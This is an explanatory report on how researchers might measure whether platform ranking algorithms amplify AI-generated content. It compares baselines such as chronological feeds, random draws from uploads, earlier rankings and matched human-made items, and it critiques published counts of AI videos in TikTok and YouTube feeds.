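# Measuring whether ranking algorithms amplify AI-generated content

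## What it means for an algorithm to amplify content

Platforms such as YouTube, TikTok and Spotify use recommender systems, programs that choose which items each person sees and in what order. People say that an algorithm has amplified an item when it gives the item more exposure than the item would have had under some other arrangement. This claim comes up often in arguments about AI-generated content, meaning text, images, audio or video made wholly or mainly by a generative model. It is hard to prove, because a feed full of AI-generated video looks the same whether the cause is the volume of uploads, viewers' choices or the ranking. Wisniak and Belli (2024), in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, point out that amplification has no agreed definition, though most people mean roughly the extra exposure that a recommender gives.

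### How platforms build a feed

The simplest kind of feed, the chronological feed, shows users posts from the accounts they follow, newest first. Twitter used something close to this, with retweets added, until 2016. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes the long shift that followed, towards feeds in which a model's predictions matter more than whom the user follows. TikTok's For You page is the best-known example. The order of posts matters even when a platform leaves nothing out, because few people scroll to the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

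A platform cannot score billions of posts every time someone opens the app, so it first collects a smaller set of candidates, typically a few hundred. Twitter started with around 1,500, according to *Context-Based Tweet Engagement Prediction* (2023). Twitter's successor, X (2026), has published code for its For You feed, which draws candidates from two places. One is a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows. The other is a search across the whole platform for posts whose numerical representation is close to a representation of the user's past activity. An AI-generated video from an unknown account gets its first chance of being shown through that search.

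A model then predicts what the user would do with each candidate, mostly from how similar users have responded to similar posts. X's model estimates fifteen probabilities per post, among them the chances that the user will like it, reply, repost it, linger on it, mute its author or report it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

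Muting, blocking and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that many people would report sinks.

The weights can change which post ranks higher even when the user's tastes stay the same. In 2018 Facebook's formula counted a reshare as thirty likes, and in 2020 the company cut that to one and a half. As a hypothetical example that ignores every other term, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of resharing it, while for an indignant political post the chances are 4% and 1%. Under the 2018 weights the photo scores 0.13 and the political post 0.34. Under the 2020 weights the photo scores about 0.10 and the political post 0.055, so the photo now ranks higher.

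Platforms also rank for different goals. YouTube ranks by expected watch time. It stopped ranking by click rate in 2012, after that approach filled the site with misleading thumbnails. TikTok appears to strongly favor videos that people finish, which helps very short ones. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) sorts feeds by four design choices: whether they reward active responses or passive watching, how narrowly they target, how much unfamiliar material they try out, and how strongly they prefer recent posts. Whether ranking amplifies AI-generated content therefore probably varies by platform.

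After scoring posts, platforms adjust the ranking. *Recommended Selves* (2026) explains that if one creator made all the posts that scored highest for a user, the system may reorder them for variety, usually because variety keeps people coming back. X lowers the scores of repeated authors and, after picking the top posts, removes any it classes as spam or gore. Platforms also demote posts, which means leaving them up but showing them to fewer people.

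Small adjustments can have very large effects on a post's reach. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and then lowered the chance that a user who had it in the feed would see it. A 10% cut barely changed the post's reach, while a 20% cut reduced it tenfold. The exact figures are specific to the simulation, but the mechanism is general. It also works in the other direction, so a post that is 10% more engaging than another may get a hundred times the reach. A slight preference for AI-made items, whether among viewers or in the model, could therefore produce an enormous gap in views, and the size of that gap would be a poor measure of the size of the preference.

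### Why AI-generated content raises the question

Reach on these platforms is very uneven. On TikTok, an account's most viewed video gets on average 64 times the views of its median video, and nobody can reliably predict which video it will be. Creators respond by posting more, even at lower quality, since each post is another chance at a hit. Generative models make each extra post nearly free to produce. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026) describes an AI-generated video with 186.5 million views in which a red-haired cat leaves her poor partner for a rich one.

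Platforms offer tools for making AI-generated content, rank the results, and often pay creators by the view. Google built its video generator Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and YouTube (2026) reported that more than a million channels a day used its AI creation tools in December. Fortune (2024) reported that Mark Zuckerberg described AI-generated content in October 2024 as the likely next wave for Facebook and Instagram. At the time, people were already making strange AI images in the hope of payments from Facebook's creator programme.

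Ranking algorithms have mostly ignored how an item was made. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) observes that engagement-based rewards are the same for two videos that hold the same attention. YouTube states that labelling a video as AI-generated does not limit its audience, and Jagjit Chawla, a Facebook vice president, told an interviewer that Facebook treats AI-generated content the same as human-made content. X's approach is less clear. According to Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the released code attaches a "slop score" to posts ("AI slop" is a common insult for low-quality, mass-produced AI content), but nothing in the release shows what the score is for.

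In July 2026, Snap announced in *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (2026) that wholly AI-generated videos would no longer be eligible for recommendation on Spotlight, Snapchat's video feed. Users can still upload such videos and their followers can still see them, and videos enhanced with Snap's own AI tools stay eligible, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. In a 2026 letter quoted in C21Media's *YouTube CEO Neal Mohan admits rise of AI slop*, Mohan promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists measures by eight platforms, though most concern labels, payments, spam or reporting. Of these, only Pinterest's control for limiting AI content and Snapchat's rule act directly on what the recommender picks.

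An algorithm may suppress AI-generated content as well as promote it, so a measure of amplification must be able to detect either effect. Some uses of the word "amplification" don't allow for this.

### Three meanings of amplification

In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) reviewed bills and policy papers, asked people what they meant by “amplification”, and found three meanings in use. They asked readers to imagine a judge who has full access to a platform's data and must rule on whether the platform amplified an item.

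On one reading, an algorithm amplifies an item if the item reaches more people than it would have if the platform had worked differently. When Twitter introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological timeline as a holdout group. Researchers could then divide the reach of a set of tweets in the ranked group by its reach in the chronological group to get an amplification ratio. If 6 in every 100 ranked users saw a tweet and 4 in every 100 chronological users did, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no amplification, and a lower ratio would mean that the ranking reduced the tweet's reach. Most platforms don't offer such a convenient comparison, so someone has to choose a baseline, usually simulate it, and decide how large a difference counts as amplification.

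Others use "amplified" to mean "shown". Stray and colleagues cite a US bill, the JAMA Act, that refers to materially enhancing the prominence of information "with respect to other information". This wording covers every item in a feed, because space and viewing time are limited and each item shown gains prominence over those left out. If a law forbade platforms to amplify a certain kind of AI-generated video in this sense, a platform would break it by showing one such video to one person, or merely by failing to suppress it. The law would in effect ban such videos, which would raise a First Amendment problem in the United States.

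Under the remaining definition, which focuses on user control, a platform amplifies an item when it shows the item to someone who did not ask for it or cannot tell why it appeared. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act takes this approach. It would exempt results that a user specifically searched for, and platforms that order posts in a way an ordinary user can understand, such as by date, alphabetically, by average rating, by number of views or at random.

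Li and Banks collected 516 Reddit posts and comments that mention "AI slop". Some users reported pressing "not interested" hundreds of times, or erasing a decade of viewing history, and still getting AI-generated videos. Threads about slop attract people who are annoyed by it, so the study doesn't show how common this experience is. The reports are consistent with *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which found that few platforms let users control how much AI-generated content they see, and that existing filters usually sort by topic rather than by how an item was made.

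Lack of control gives odd results as a test for amplification, though. People use recommenders so that they don't have to ask for each item. A feed sorted by number of views would easily pass the bill's test, yet it would put the red-haired cat near the top for everyone. A ranked feed might show a user AI videos she never wanted and still show her fewer than the chronological feed would. Her complaint would be fair, but it would be about control rather than amplification.

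### A definition that someone could measure

In 2022, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani thought the word "amplification" too ambiguous for use in law. Their *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023) tries to make the term usable in research. It defines relative algorithmic amplification as a change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with an alternative, "holding user behavior constant". This is a more precise version of the comparative reading, and the paper lists five things that a study must get right to measure it.

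A study must define AI-generated content and show how it identified it. "AI-generated video" may mean only clips that a model made from a prompt, which Snap's rule covers, or it may also include real footage that someone altered with AI, which YouTube's disclosure rule partly covers. Detection errors also distort the result. If 10 videos in 100 are AI-generated, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the human-made ones, it flags 9 AI videos and, on average, 4.5 human-made ones, so a third of the "AI" sample is human-made. If all the videos started with equal exposure and the ranking doubled it only for the AI videos, the study would report a ratio of about 1.67 instead of 2.

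Any claim that an algorithm amplifies content must specify a baseline for comparison. The baseline could be, for example, a chronological feed, a random selection or last year's version of the same recommender, but none of these is neutral. The choice can determine the result. For example, a chronological feed of followed accounts gives almost no exposure to an AI video from an account without followers, so nearly any recommender will seem to amplify that video.

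The outcome should be impressions, where one impression is one showing of one item to one user. Likes and shares reflect the audience more than the ranking, and some of those on AI videos may come from bots, as many of the Reddit users suspected. The Twitter ratio instead used reach, the number of different people who saw the item. A video that a hundred people each see ten times has a thousand impressions and a reach of one hundred.

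The harder task is to separate the algorithm's effect from the behaviour of its users. If AI-generated cat videos get more impressions than filmed ones, perhaps the ranking model favours something about generated footage, or perhaps viewers are more likely to watch the generated videos to the end. A researcher who compares an AI-made item with a similar human-made item under the same ranking rule (an origin comparison) cannot distinguish these explanations without also controlling how viewers respond. Measuring amplification as defined here requires a ranking comparison, which applies two ranking rules to the same pool of videos and the same viewer habits. Platforms can run one by randomly assigning users to different rankings. Outsiders can get closer to one by fixing behaviour in advance, for instance by always clicking the third recommended video.

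A study must also state its time horizon, because habits change. In some experiments users took three to six months to adapt to a new ranking, and uploaders adapt too. This probably matters more for AI-generated video than for most content, because its makers can change their output so easily. Suppose a platform tests a demotion of AI videos on 5% of its users, and the uploaders lose little income and carry on as before. If the platform then demotes the videos for everyone, many uploaders may stop, and AI impressions will fall more than the test suggested. Uploaders may also learn to disguise their videos, in which case impressions will fall less.

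### Share and volume

Even a study that meets all five demands can report its result in two ways that disagree. It can count the impressions that AI-generated items received, or it can give those impressions as a share of the total. Suppose that a ranked feed keeps people scrolling for longer than the baseline feed does:

| | Baseline feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All impressions | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
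| AI-generated items | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Human-made items | 90 | 138 | 1.53 |
| AI share of impressions | 10% | 8% | 0.8 |

A ranking algorithm can reduce the AI-generated share of a feed while increasing the number of AI-generated items people see. Suppose the AI share of impressions falls from 10% to 8% while total impressions rise from 100 to 150. The platform and a critic could then both be right if one reported that the AI share fell by a fifth and the other that people see 20% more AI-generated items. The ratio for volume is the ratio for share multiplied by the ratio for total impressions, or 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. AI impressions would fall in this example only if the share dropped below 6.7%. The share can also rise while volume falls. If people dislike a new ranking and total impressions fall from 100 to 60 while the AI share rises from 10% to 15%, AI impressions fall from 10 to 9.

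Volume is the more relevant measure if the concern is deceptive videos, where each viewing may do harm. Human creators who fear being crowded out will care more about share, and in the table the ranking helps human-made items slightly more than AI-made ones. A study that reports only the make-up of a feed, such as the percentage of the first hundred posts that are AI-generated, measures share but not how much longer people scroll.

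The AI share of impressions also differs from the supply share, the proportion of uploads that are AI-generated. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports that the music service received almost 75,000 such tracks a day, while AI-generated music made up only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer judged 85% of those AI-music streams fraudulent. Part of the explanation for the gap is that Deezer keeps the tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, as We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026) notes. Dividing the stream share by the upload share doesn't measure the effect of this exclusion, because the 44% covers only new uploads, while streams are spread over the whole catalogue, including decades of music recorded before these tools existed. New songs by unknown humans also get few streams.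 Measuring the effect would require comparing streams of the same AI-generated tracks with the exclusion on and with it off.

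## Which baseline to compare against

A ranking comparison could test the same AI-generated tracks with Deezer's exclusion on and then off, to measure how much the rule reduces their exposure. A musician who competes with those tracks may instead want to know whether the service would have recommended a given song less if a person had made it. People often merge these questions, but answering one does little to answer the other.

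### Two kinds of comparison

In a ranking comparison the items stay the same and the rule changes:

amplification ratio = (impressions of the AI items under the ranking studied) ÷ (impressions of the same items under the baseline)

In an origin comparison the rule stays the same and the maker changes:

origin ratio = (impressions of the AI items) ÷ (impressions of comparable human-made items), both under the ranking studied

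Suppose a set of AI videos gets 300 impressions under a platform's ranking and would get 200 in a chronological feed, while a comparable set of filmed videos gets 600 and would get 500. The ranking amplifies the AI videos by a factor of 1.5 relative to the chronological feed, but they get only half as many impressions as the filmed videos, an origin ratio of 0.5. A journalist could therefore accurately report either that the algorithm boosts AI video or that AI video does badly under it.

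The ranking also amplifies the filmed videos, by a factor of 1.2. Dividing the AI videos' 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the ranking helps the AI videos more than the filmed ones. Lum and Lazovich (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"*, separate worries about harmful content, where any exposure is unwelcome, from worries about unfairness between groups. Assessing unfairness requires comparing amplification across groups.

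### The chronological feed

Lum and Lazovich call the chronological feed the most commonly proposed baseline. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, cites earlier work that compared chronological feeds with the ranked feeds of Twitter, Facebook and Instagram. A chronological feed is easy to understand, and it starts from users' own choices of whom to follow. People have also used such feeds, so researchers sometimes have real data on them, as they did with Twitter's holdout group.

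Stray and colleagues object that a chronological feed rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. AI makes both problems worse. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes a team that used to take five days to make a five-minute animated science video and now makes three to five a day by having a model write code that draws the frames. The same followers' chronological feeds would therefore contain 15 to 25 times as many of the team's videos.

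*Just Another Hour on TikTok* (Steel, Schirmer and colleagues, 2025) found five accounts that posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times in an hour. Anyone who followed one of them in a chronological feed would get a new post every 0.6 to 2.4 seconds. On TikTok, where a model chooses what people see, those posts got about 1.9 views each. Compared with a chronological feed, TikTok's ranking could seem to suppress such accounts severely, even though most of their followers would prefer to see fewer of these posts.

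The baseline is high for accounts that flood their followers with posts, which lowers the ratio and can hide amplification. For accounts without followers, the baseline is low, which raises the ratio and can exaggerate amplification. A single ratio for all AI-generated content mixes these distortions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

A chronological baseline barely makes sense on some platforms. A chronological list of every new item on YouTube or Spotify would be useless. On Facebook, someone has to decide whether to include posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on, and each decision changes the result. Stray and colleagues count TikTok among the platforms where a chronological baseline works best, because its users follow accounts. That seems questionable, because TikTok's main feed depends far more on predictions than on follows, so a feed of followed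 accounts would be a different product.

Even on X, where a chronological baseline fits most naturally, the Following tab is no longer chronological by default. In November 2025, X began ranking it with Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as Social Media Today reported. Users can still switch to chronological order, but a researcher who doesn't switch will be comparing one ranked feed with another.

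*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's For You feed with the Following feed by reading both with the same account. This removes differences between the people assigned to each feed, but the paper acknowledges that engaging with posts in one feed may change what X infers about the user and so alter the other feed.

### A random draw from all uploads

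If a platform filled every feed at random, AI items' share of impressions would, on average, equal their share of uploads. Dividing their actual share of impressions by their share of uploads therefore gives an amplification ratio relative to random selection. This baseline ignores which accounts users follow.

Outsiders can estimate this baseline without help from the platform. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) does so by generating random video identifiers and keeping the ones that lead to a video. YouTube identifiers have 11 characters, while TikTok identifiers are long numbers that partly encode the second a video was posted. Sampling takes a few hours for YouTube and months for TikTok. The effort seems worthwhile because platforms' own samples can be poor. The paper cites an audit of TikTok's tool for researchers in which more than 55% of the supposedly random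 videos dated from a Saturday.

The harder problem is deciding which uploads a random baseline should draw from. Of about 12 million TikTok posts made in one hour of April 2024, Steel and colleagues could still retrieve about 5 million. Of all the posts, 23% had been deleted and another 23% were unavailable because of privacy settings. A private video could never have reached strangers, so it shouldn't count. Whether to count a deleted video is less clear, since the platform may have shown it to thousands of people first. Language and region matter too. Most TikTok videos come from outside the United States, so a feed drawn from all of them would show an American viewer many videos they couldn't understand.

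A lottery would also give most of its places to videos that hardly anyone watches. On YouTube, a video with 150 views ranks in the 68th percentile, according to Zheng and colleagues, and one with a few thousand is in the top 10%. Many uploaders don't want a large audience. Any feed that people would willingly use must differ greatly from a random draw, and that alone will push some kinds of content above 1 and others below it.

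Guinaudeau (2025) took a very large random sample of American TikTok videos and found that political videos made up 1% of content but 3% of consumption, three times the share expected from a random draw. Guinaudeau reported no clear bias in the algorithm or in demand, and found that attention was extremely concentrated on a small elite of producers. A few very popular accounts could create this gap under many different ranking algorithms.

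For AI-generated content, the gap may well be in the opposite direction. If AI tools lead people to upload many videos that nobody would want to watch, AI items will get a smaller share of impressions than of uploads, even under a ranking that treats equally appealing videos alike. Estimates of the AI share of uploads also vary widely. Steel and colleagues found an AI tag on 0.5% of the TikTok posts they studied. In *Scale over Preference*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI videos made up about 30% of uploads to one channel of a Chinese video platform from June 2024 to May 2025. Some of that difference must come from how each team identified AI videos, but a researcher who borrowed the wrong figure could be off by a factor of sixty.

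### An earlier or simpler ranking rule

Platforms usually choose between their current ranking and a slightly different one, rather than a random one. Stray and colleagues accordingly mention the previous version of a platform's algorithm, or a standard recommendation method from a textbook, as possible baselines. A platform might actually run either one.

Shi and colleagues compared two ranking rules, one based on how viewers in general had responded to a video and the other based on the individual viewer's responses. Across 4,735 matched pairs of viewers, AI videos took up a smaller share of the feed under the rule that used everyone's responses. Neither rule is a more natural baseline than the other, but the result would be useful to a platform that wanted to show less AI video.

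The previous version may itself have amplified AI content, though. Suppose a regulator allowed each update to raise AI impressions by at most 25% over the version before. Five updates could each pass and together multiply AI impressions by 1.25⁵, or about 3. The regulator could avoid this by always comparing with the same old version, but that version would become a less reliable baseline over time. The training data for a 2022 model contained very few AI-generated videos, so its scores for today's uploads might be close to guesswork. Uploaders have also spent years adapting to the newer rankings, so their videos would probably do worse under the old one, which would raise the ratio.

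Researchers who use an old ranking as the baseline also have to specify how much of the old platform they restore with it. Lum and Lazovich argue that "the algorithm" is really the entire system, including search, account suggestions, moderation models and hand-written business rules. Snap, for example, excludes wholly AI-generated videos from Spotlight recommendations. If Snap compared this year's ranking model with last year's and kept the exclusion in place for both, neither would recommend any of those videos, and the amplification ratio would be undefined because its denominator would be zero. If Snap lifted the exclusion only for the old model, the ratio would be close to zero.

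Outsiders can inspect and reproduce a textbook method. But textbooks contain many methods, each with adjustable settings, so a researcher who chose among them after seeing the results could get a wide range of ratios.

### What users want

People who complain about AI videos usually mean that they didn't want them, and hearing that a chronological feed contained more would do little to reassure them. This suggests using what people want as the baseline. Researchers can ask people what they want, infer it from their behavior, or look at the settings they choose.

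Asking people how much AI content they want is the most direct method, and some experiments have built feeds from the answers. But an answer such as "about 10% AI" only sets a target. If AI items make up 20% of the feed, people are getting twice as much as they want, but the ranking isn't necessarily responsible, since a surge in AI uploads could have the same effect. The target can serve as a baseline for the ranking only when someone specifies a ranking rule that would deliver the 10%. People's answers also reflect only the AI videos they have noticed, and they may be enjoying others without knowing it.

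Inferring what people want from their behaviour is circular when the platform does so too. If a researcher treats watch time as evidence of what people want, and the platform ranks by predicted watch time, the ratio will tend towards 1 whatever the feed contains. The feed also affects behaviour, because people can only watch what it shows them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), a study of TikTok and Instagram, examined search results instead of feeds because people who engage with AI content get more of it in their feeds.

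A search seems to be a clearer but still limited sign of intent. Stray and colleagues ask whether someone who searches for "politics" and gets popular conspiracy theories about politicians intended to see them. Similarly, a search for "cats" doesn't show whether the person would accept AI-generated cats.

Settings are a better record of what a user intended. TikTok added one for AI-generated content in November 2025, which lets users turn AI content down but not off (TechRepublic, *New TikTok Features Let Users Decide How Much AI Fills Their Feed*, 2025). Pinterest now has a control for AI content in teenagers' recommendations, which *Pinterest Gives Parents a Say in How Much AI Content Teens See* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes as a tool for parents. YouTube has no equivalent block (Oisin, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It*, 2026). *You can block AI slop and spam on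 these social media platforms* (Egbon, 2026) also finds that some sites offer filters while others leave users to filter content themselves. A baseline that relies on such settings is therefore possible only on some platforms.

Even where users can set how much AI content they see, the setting rarely gives a number to use as a baseline. Someone who moves a slider to "less" wants less than the current ranking shows, so the baseline depends on the ranking being tested. TikTok's slider also works only on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-generated. eWeek's *TikTok Gives Users More Control Over AI Videos* notes that creators forget to add labels, and that labels can disappear when people download a video and upload it again. Comparing feeds before and after a user moves the slider is a good test of whether the slider works, but not of whether the default feed amplifies AI content.

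### A matched human-made item

In an origin comparison, the baseline is a human-made item that resembles the AI-made one. Shi and colleagues built 178,854 pairs of videos, matched on factors such as category and the creator's characteristics. Over the 31 days after upload, the AI videos got fewer showings than the human-made ones, with a median difference of 59 showings. In the lab, researchers can match items more closely by having a model rewrite a human text so that both versions mean the same thing.

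The measured gap in impressions between AI videos and others depends on what the researcher matches. If viewers abandon AI videos sooner and the ranking therefore shows them less, matching only on topic and creator leaves the effect of viewers' taste in the gap. Also matching on how long people watched removes most of that effect, so the remaining gap is closer to a difference in how the ranking treats videos that viewers like equally well. A creator who wants to know whether using AI will shrink his audience needs the comparison that includes taste, while someone investigating whether the model itself penalises AI footage needs the one that also matches on watch time.

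Many AI videos have no human-made counterpart to match. A person could have animated the saga of the red-haired cat, but few people would have paid for it. Matching drops such videos, and they may be the ones people have in mind when they complain about AI content.

Counting by item can also mislead. Suppose one creator posts ten AI videos that get 100 impressions each, and another posts a single filmed video that gets 500. The origin ratio is 0.2 per video but 2 per creator, because the AI creator gets 1,000 impressions in total. The filmed video may also have lost impressions to the AI videos, since they compete for the same places in the feed. If so, the human-made baseline is lower than it would be without AI content, and the origin ratio is higher.

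### One feed, four ratios

In a hypothetical example, AI items make up 20% of impressions in a platform's ranked feed, 30% of uploads, 5% of a chronological feed and 16% of impressions under the previous ranking, and users say they want 10%. Dividing 20% by each of the other figures gives ratios of about 0.67, 4, 1.25 and 2, respectively.

| Baseline | AI share under the baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
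| Random draw from uploads | 30% | 0.67 |
| Chronological feed | 5% | 4 |
| Previous ranking | 16% | 1.25 |
| What users say they want | 10% | 2 |

The platform could announce that its feed shows a third less AI content than a random draw would, while a critic could say that the algorithm quadruples the AI share relative to a chronological feed. Both would be correct about the same feed. A regulator who looked only at the latest update would see an increase of a quarter, because the previous ranking had already multiplied the chronological feed's AI share by 3.2 (3.2 × 1.25 = 4).

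All four are ratios of shares, so they leave out any change in how long people scroll.

The result can change even within one baseline. Suppose the platform deletes half of the AI uploads as spam within a day. Of every 100 uploads, 15 AI items and 70 human-made ones remain, so AI items make up 17.6% of what is left. The ratio against that smaller pool is 1.13, so the feed that seemed to suppress AI content now seems to amplify it slightly.

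The upload figures also allow a crude origin comparison, if the impressions all go to the same set of uploads. AI items get 20% of impressions from 30% of uploads, or 0.67 times the average per upload. Human-made items get 80% from 70%, or 1.14 times the average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an origin ratio of 0.58. This is lower than 0.67 because the random draw compares AI items with all uploads, including AI ones, while the origin ratio compares them with human-made items alone. Without matching, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from AI and how much from other differences, such as new accounts or dull subjects.

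### Can any baseline be neutral?

A baseline without platform intervention is hard to define. Keller (2021), in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, uses "amplification" for features that give content more exposure than a platform's basic hosting or transmission does, but adds that "neutral" platform behaviour is as hard to define as "amplifying" behaviour. If basic hosting is the baseline, nearly everything in a recommended feed counts as amplified, so the ratio hardly distinguishes AI content from anything else.

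Lum and Lazovich argue that the chronological feed is a flawed baseline because it depends on whom people follow, and people follow accounts partly because the platform showed or suggested them. The baseline therefore already includes past amplification, which the calculation then subtracts.

Lum and Lazovich illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts. At each step, every account posts a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The closer a post's number is to a user's, the more relevant it is to that user. The ranking gives a few randomly chosen accounts an unearned boost, b. A boost of 1 raises a post as much as moving its number one standard deviation closer to the user's would. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 steps, Lum and Lazovich divide the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feed by their appearances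 in a chronological one.

When the ranking has always had the same boost, the measured ratio is 1 at every value of b, because the favoured accounts have gained enough extra followers that the chronological feed favours them just as much. When the past boost was 1 and the present one is small, the ratio falls below 1, so accounts that still get special treatment appear to be disadvantaged. If the ranking was fair during the first 50 steps, a large present boost produces a ratio of about 4.

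The simulation is very simple, as Lum and Lazovich say, and real people don't follow accounts at random. But the mechanism surely applies to AI content. If Facebook's recommender spent a year showing a page of AI images to strangers, and a million of them followed it, the page's posts would later reach many people even in a chronological feed. A researcher who compared the ranked feed with a chronological one at that point could find no amplification.

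Other baselines also reflect past ranking decisions. Platforms train each ranking model on behaviour that earlier models influenced. People upload the kind of content that has earned them views or money, so past rankings affect even a random sample of uploads. Users' stated preferences may depend on what they are used to seeing.

Lum and Lazovich conclude that in many cases researchers should drop the baseline. They suggest counting impressions for overtly harmful content, and measuring how unequally exposure is spread, along with how satisfied readers are, for unfairness. Counting impressions would work well for, say, a deceptive AI video of a politician, where the number of people who saw it matters more than how many would have seen it in another feed. But researchers can't tell from a count whether changing the ranking would have helped, which platforms and regulators often need to know.

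The other reply is to keep using a baseline without claiming that it is neutral. On this view, a baseline only has to fit the question, and researchers have to choose it before they see the results. Stray and colleagues accept that no baseline is correct, and recommend stating the choice and comparing several. *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (Cen, Mądry and Shah, 2023) goes further and proposes making a baseline the legal standard. Each user would have a baseline feed, such as the posts of followed accounts in chronological order, and the platform's feed would have to stay close to it. Roughly, this means the two feeds must carry similar enough information to lead the user to similar decisions. An auditor could check this without seeing the platform's code or users' private data.

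Cen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not always be good. A user who enjoys conspiracy theories will have them in the baseline feed, and the platform would generally have to keep showing them. The same would be true of someone who follows twenty accounts that post AI images all day. But the baseline offers a standard that varies from user to user and doesn't require the government to decide which content is acceptable.

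This reply seems right about most of what researchers want to know. Given whom people follow today, the simulation's ratio of 1 is exactly right as a measure of how much exposure the ranking gives these accounts relative to a chronological feed. The problem comes when someone reports that ratio as evidence of whether the platform has favoured these accounts over the years, because on that question it is badly wrong.

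If researchers fix the baseline in advance, the platform in the invented example can't choose 0.67 after seeing all four ratios, and its critic can't choose 4. People with different interests will still disagree about which question a law or study should ask. AI content also changes the pool so fast that a fixed percentage soon goes out of date. Suppose the AI share of uploads doubles to 60% while the AI share of impressions rises from 20% to 30%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 1 if researchers keep using the old upload share of 30%, but falls to 0.5 if they use the new one. Researchers should therefore fix the rule for the baseline, such as a random draw from that month's public uploads, and recalculate the percentage each time they measure.

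## Counts of AI-generated content in feeds and search results

Most published figures on AI content in feeds come from people who opened a feed or a page of search results and counted what they saw. These counts give the AI share under the platform's own ranking, which is the numerator of an amplification ratio, but no baseline to divide it by. They also depend on how reliably the counters recognised AI-generated items, and mistakes can make real amplification look smaller or make it appear where there is none.

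### Two new accounts

In October 2025 Kapwing, a company that sells video software, opened a new YouTube account and looked at the first 500 videos in the account's Shorts feed. According to Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, 104 of them (21%) were AI-generated. Kapwing also classed 165 (33%) as "brainrot", an overlapping category of compulsive, nonsensical videos often made with AI. Neither kind appeared among the first 16 videos.

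Kapwing ran the same test on TikTok in May 2026. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* gives the result as 294 AI slop videos out of 500, or 59%, starting with the very first video. (One heading in the same report has "One in Three", which doesn't match the count.)

Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* compared the two results directly, as Kapwing had, but the tests were seven months apart and AI video was growing fast. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, and Makeinfluence, a marketing company, cites a later TikTok figure of over 3 billion. A YouTube test in May 2026 might have found far more than 21%.

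In the TikTok test, Kapwing used a broader standard for "slop" than its own definition. It defines slop as "careless, low-quality content" that people generate automatically to collect views or sway opinion, but it counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, as well as low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. A careful animation that a science teacher made with a video model would count, so the 59% is better read as the share of videos that looked AI-made.

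The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* generalises from one account to new users. Its 500 videos weren't independent draws, because they all went to that account and TikTok adapts each feed to the account's location, language and behaviour. If they had been independent, the margin of error around 59% would be about 4 percentage points. Suppose instead that the AI share varies between new accounts with a standard deviation of 11 points (an invented figure, since the variation can't be estimated from one account). The margin for a single account would then be about 22 points, and viewing 5,000 videos instead of 500 would hardly reduce it. Ten accounts with 50 videos each would take about the same work and cut the margin to 8 points.

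The tester may have affected the feed too. Someone who judges videos by eye will probably linger on the doubtful ones, and a ranking algorithm that rewards watch time could then show more like them. Kapwing doesn't report how long its tester watched each video.

The same caution applies to a figure in The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Over several weeks, Times reporters watched videos from children's channels such as CoComelon and Bluey, then scrolled through recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, which followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. Because the figure comes from a single session, it doesn't show what children on YouTube generally see.

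### Tag pages and search results

Kapwing also judged by hand 10,742 videos that TikTok featured on the pages of popular hashtags in 20 categories. AI slop made up 57.4% of the 2,000 videos in the Kids category, about a third in Science and Education, Health, and History, and less than 2% in Fitness, Music, and Fashion. People had made only three of 100 videos on the #cartoonkids page.

Kapwing describes the 57.4% as the AI-generated share of all TikTok videos aimed at children, which overstates the finding because the sample contains only videos that TikTok featured under tags that Kapwing selected. The differences between categories are more useful. At Kapwing's rates, a feed of 40% children's videos and 60% fashion would be about 24% AI, while one of 10% children's videos and 90% fashion would be about 7% AI, even if the ranking did not depend on whether videos were AI-generated. Much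 of the difference in AI content between two users' feeds could therefore come from the subjects of the videos.

For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, researchers at the non-profit AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram in June 2025 for 13 hashtags, including #trump, #health, #history and #pope with their translations. They used new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. Two coders independently judged the top 30 results of each search.

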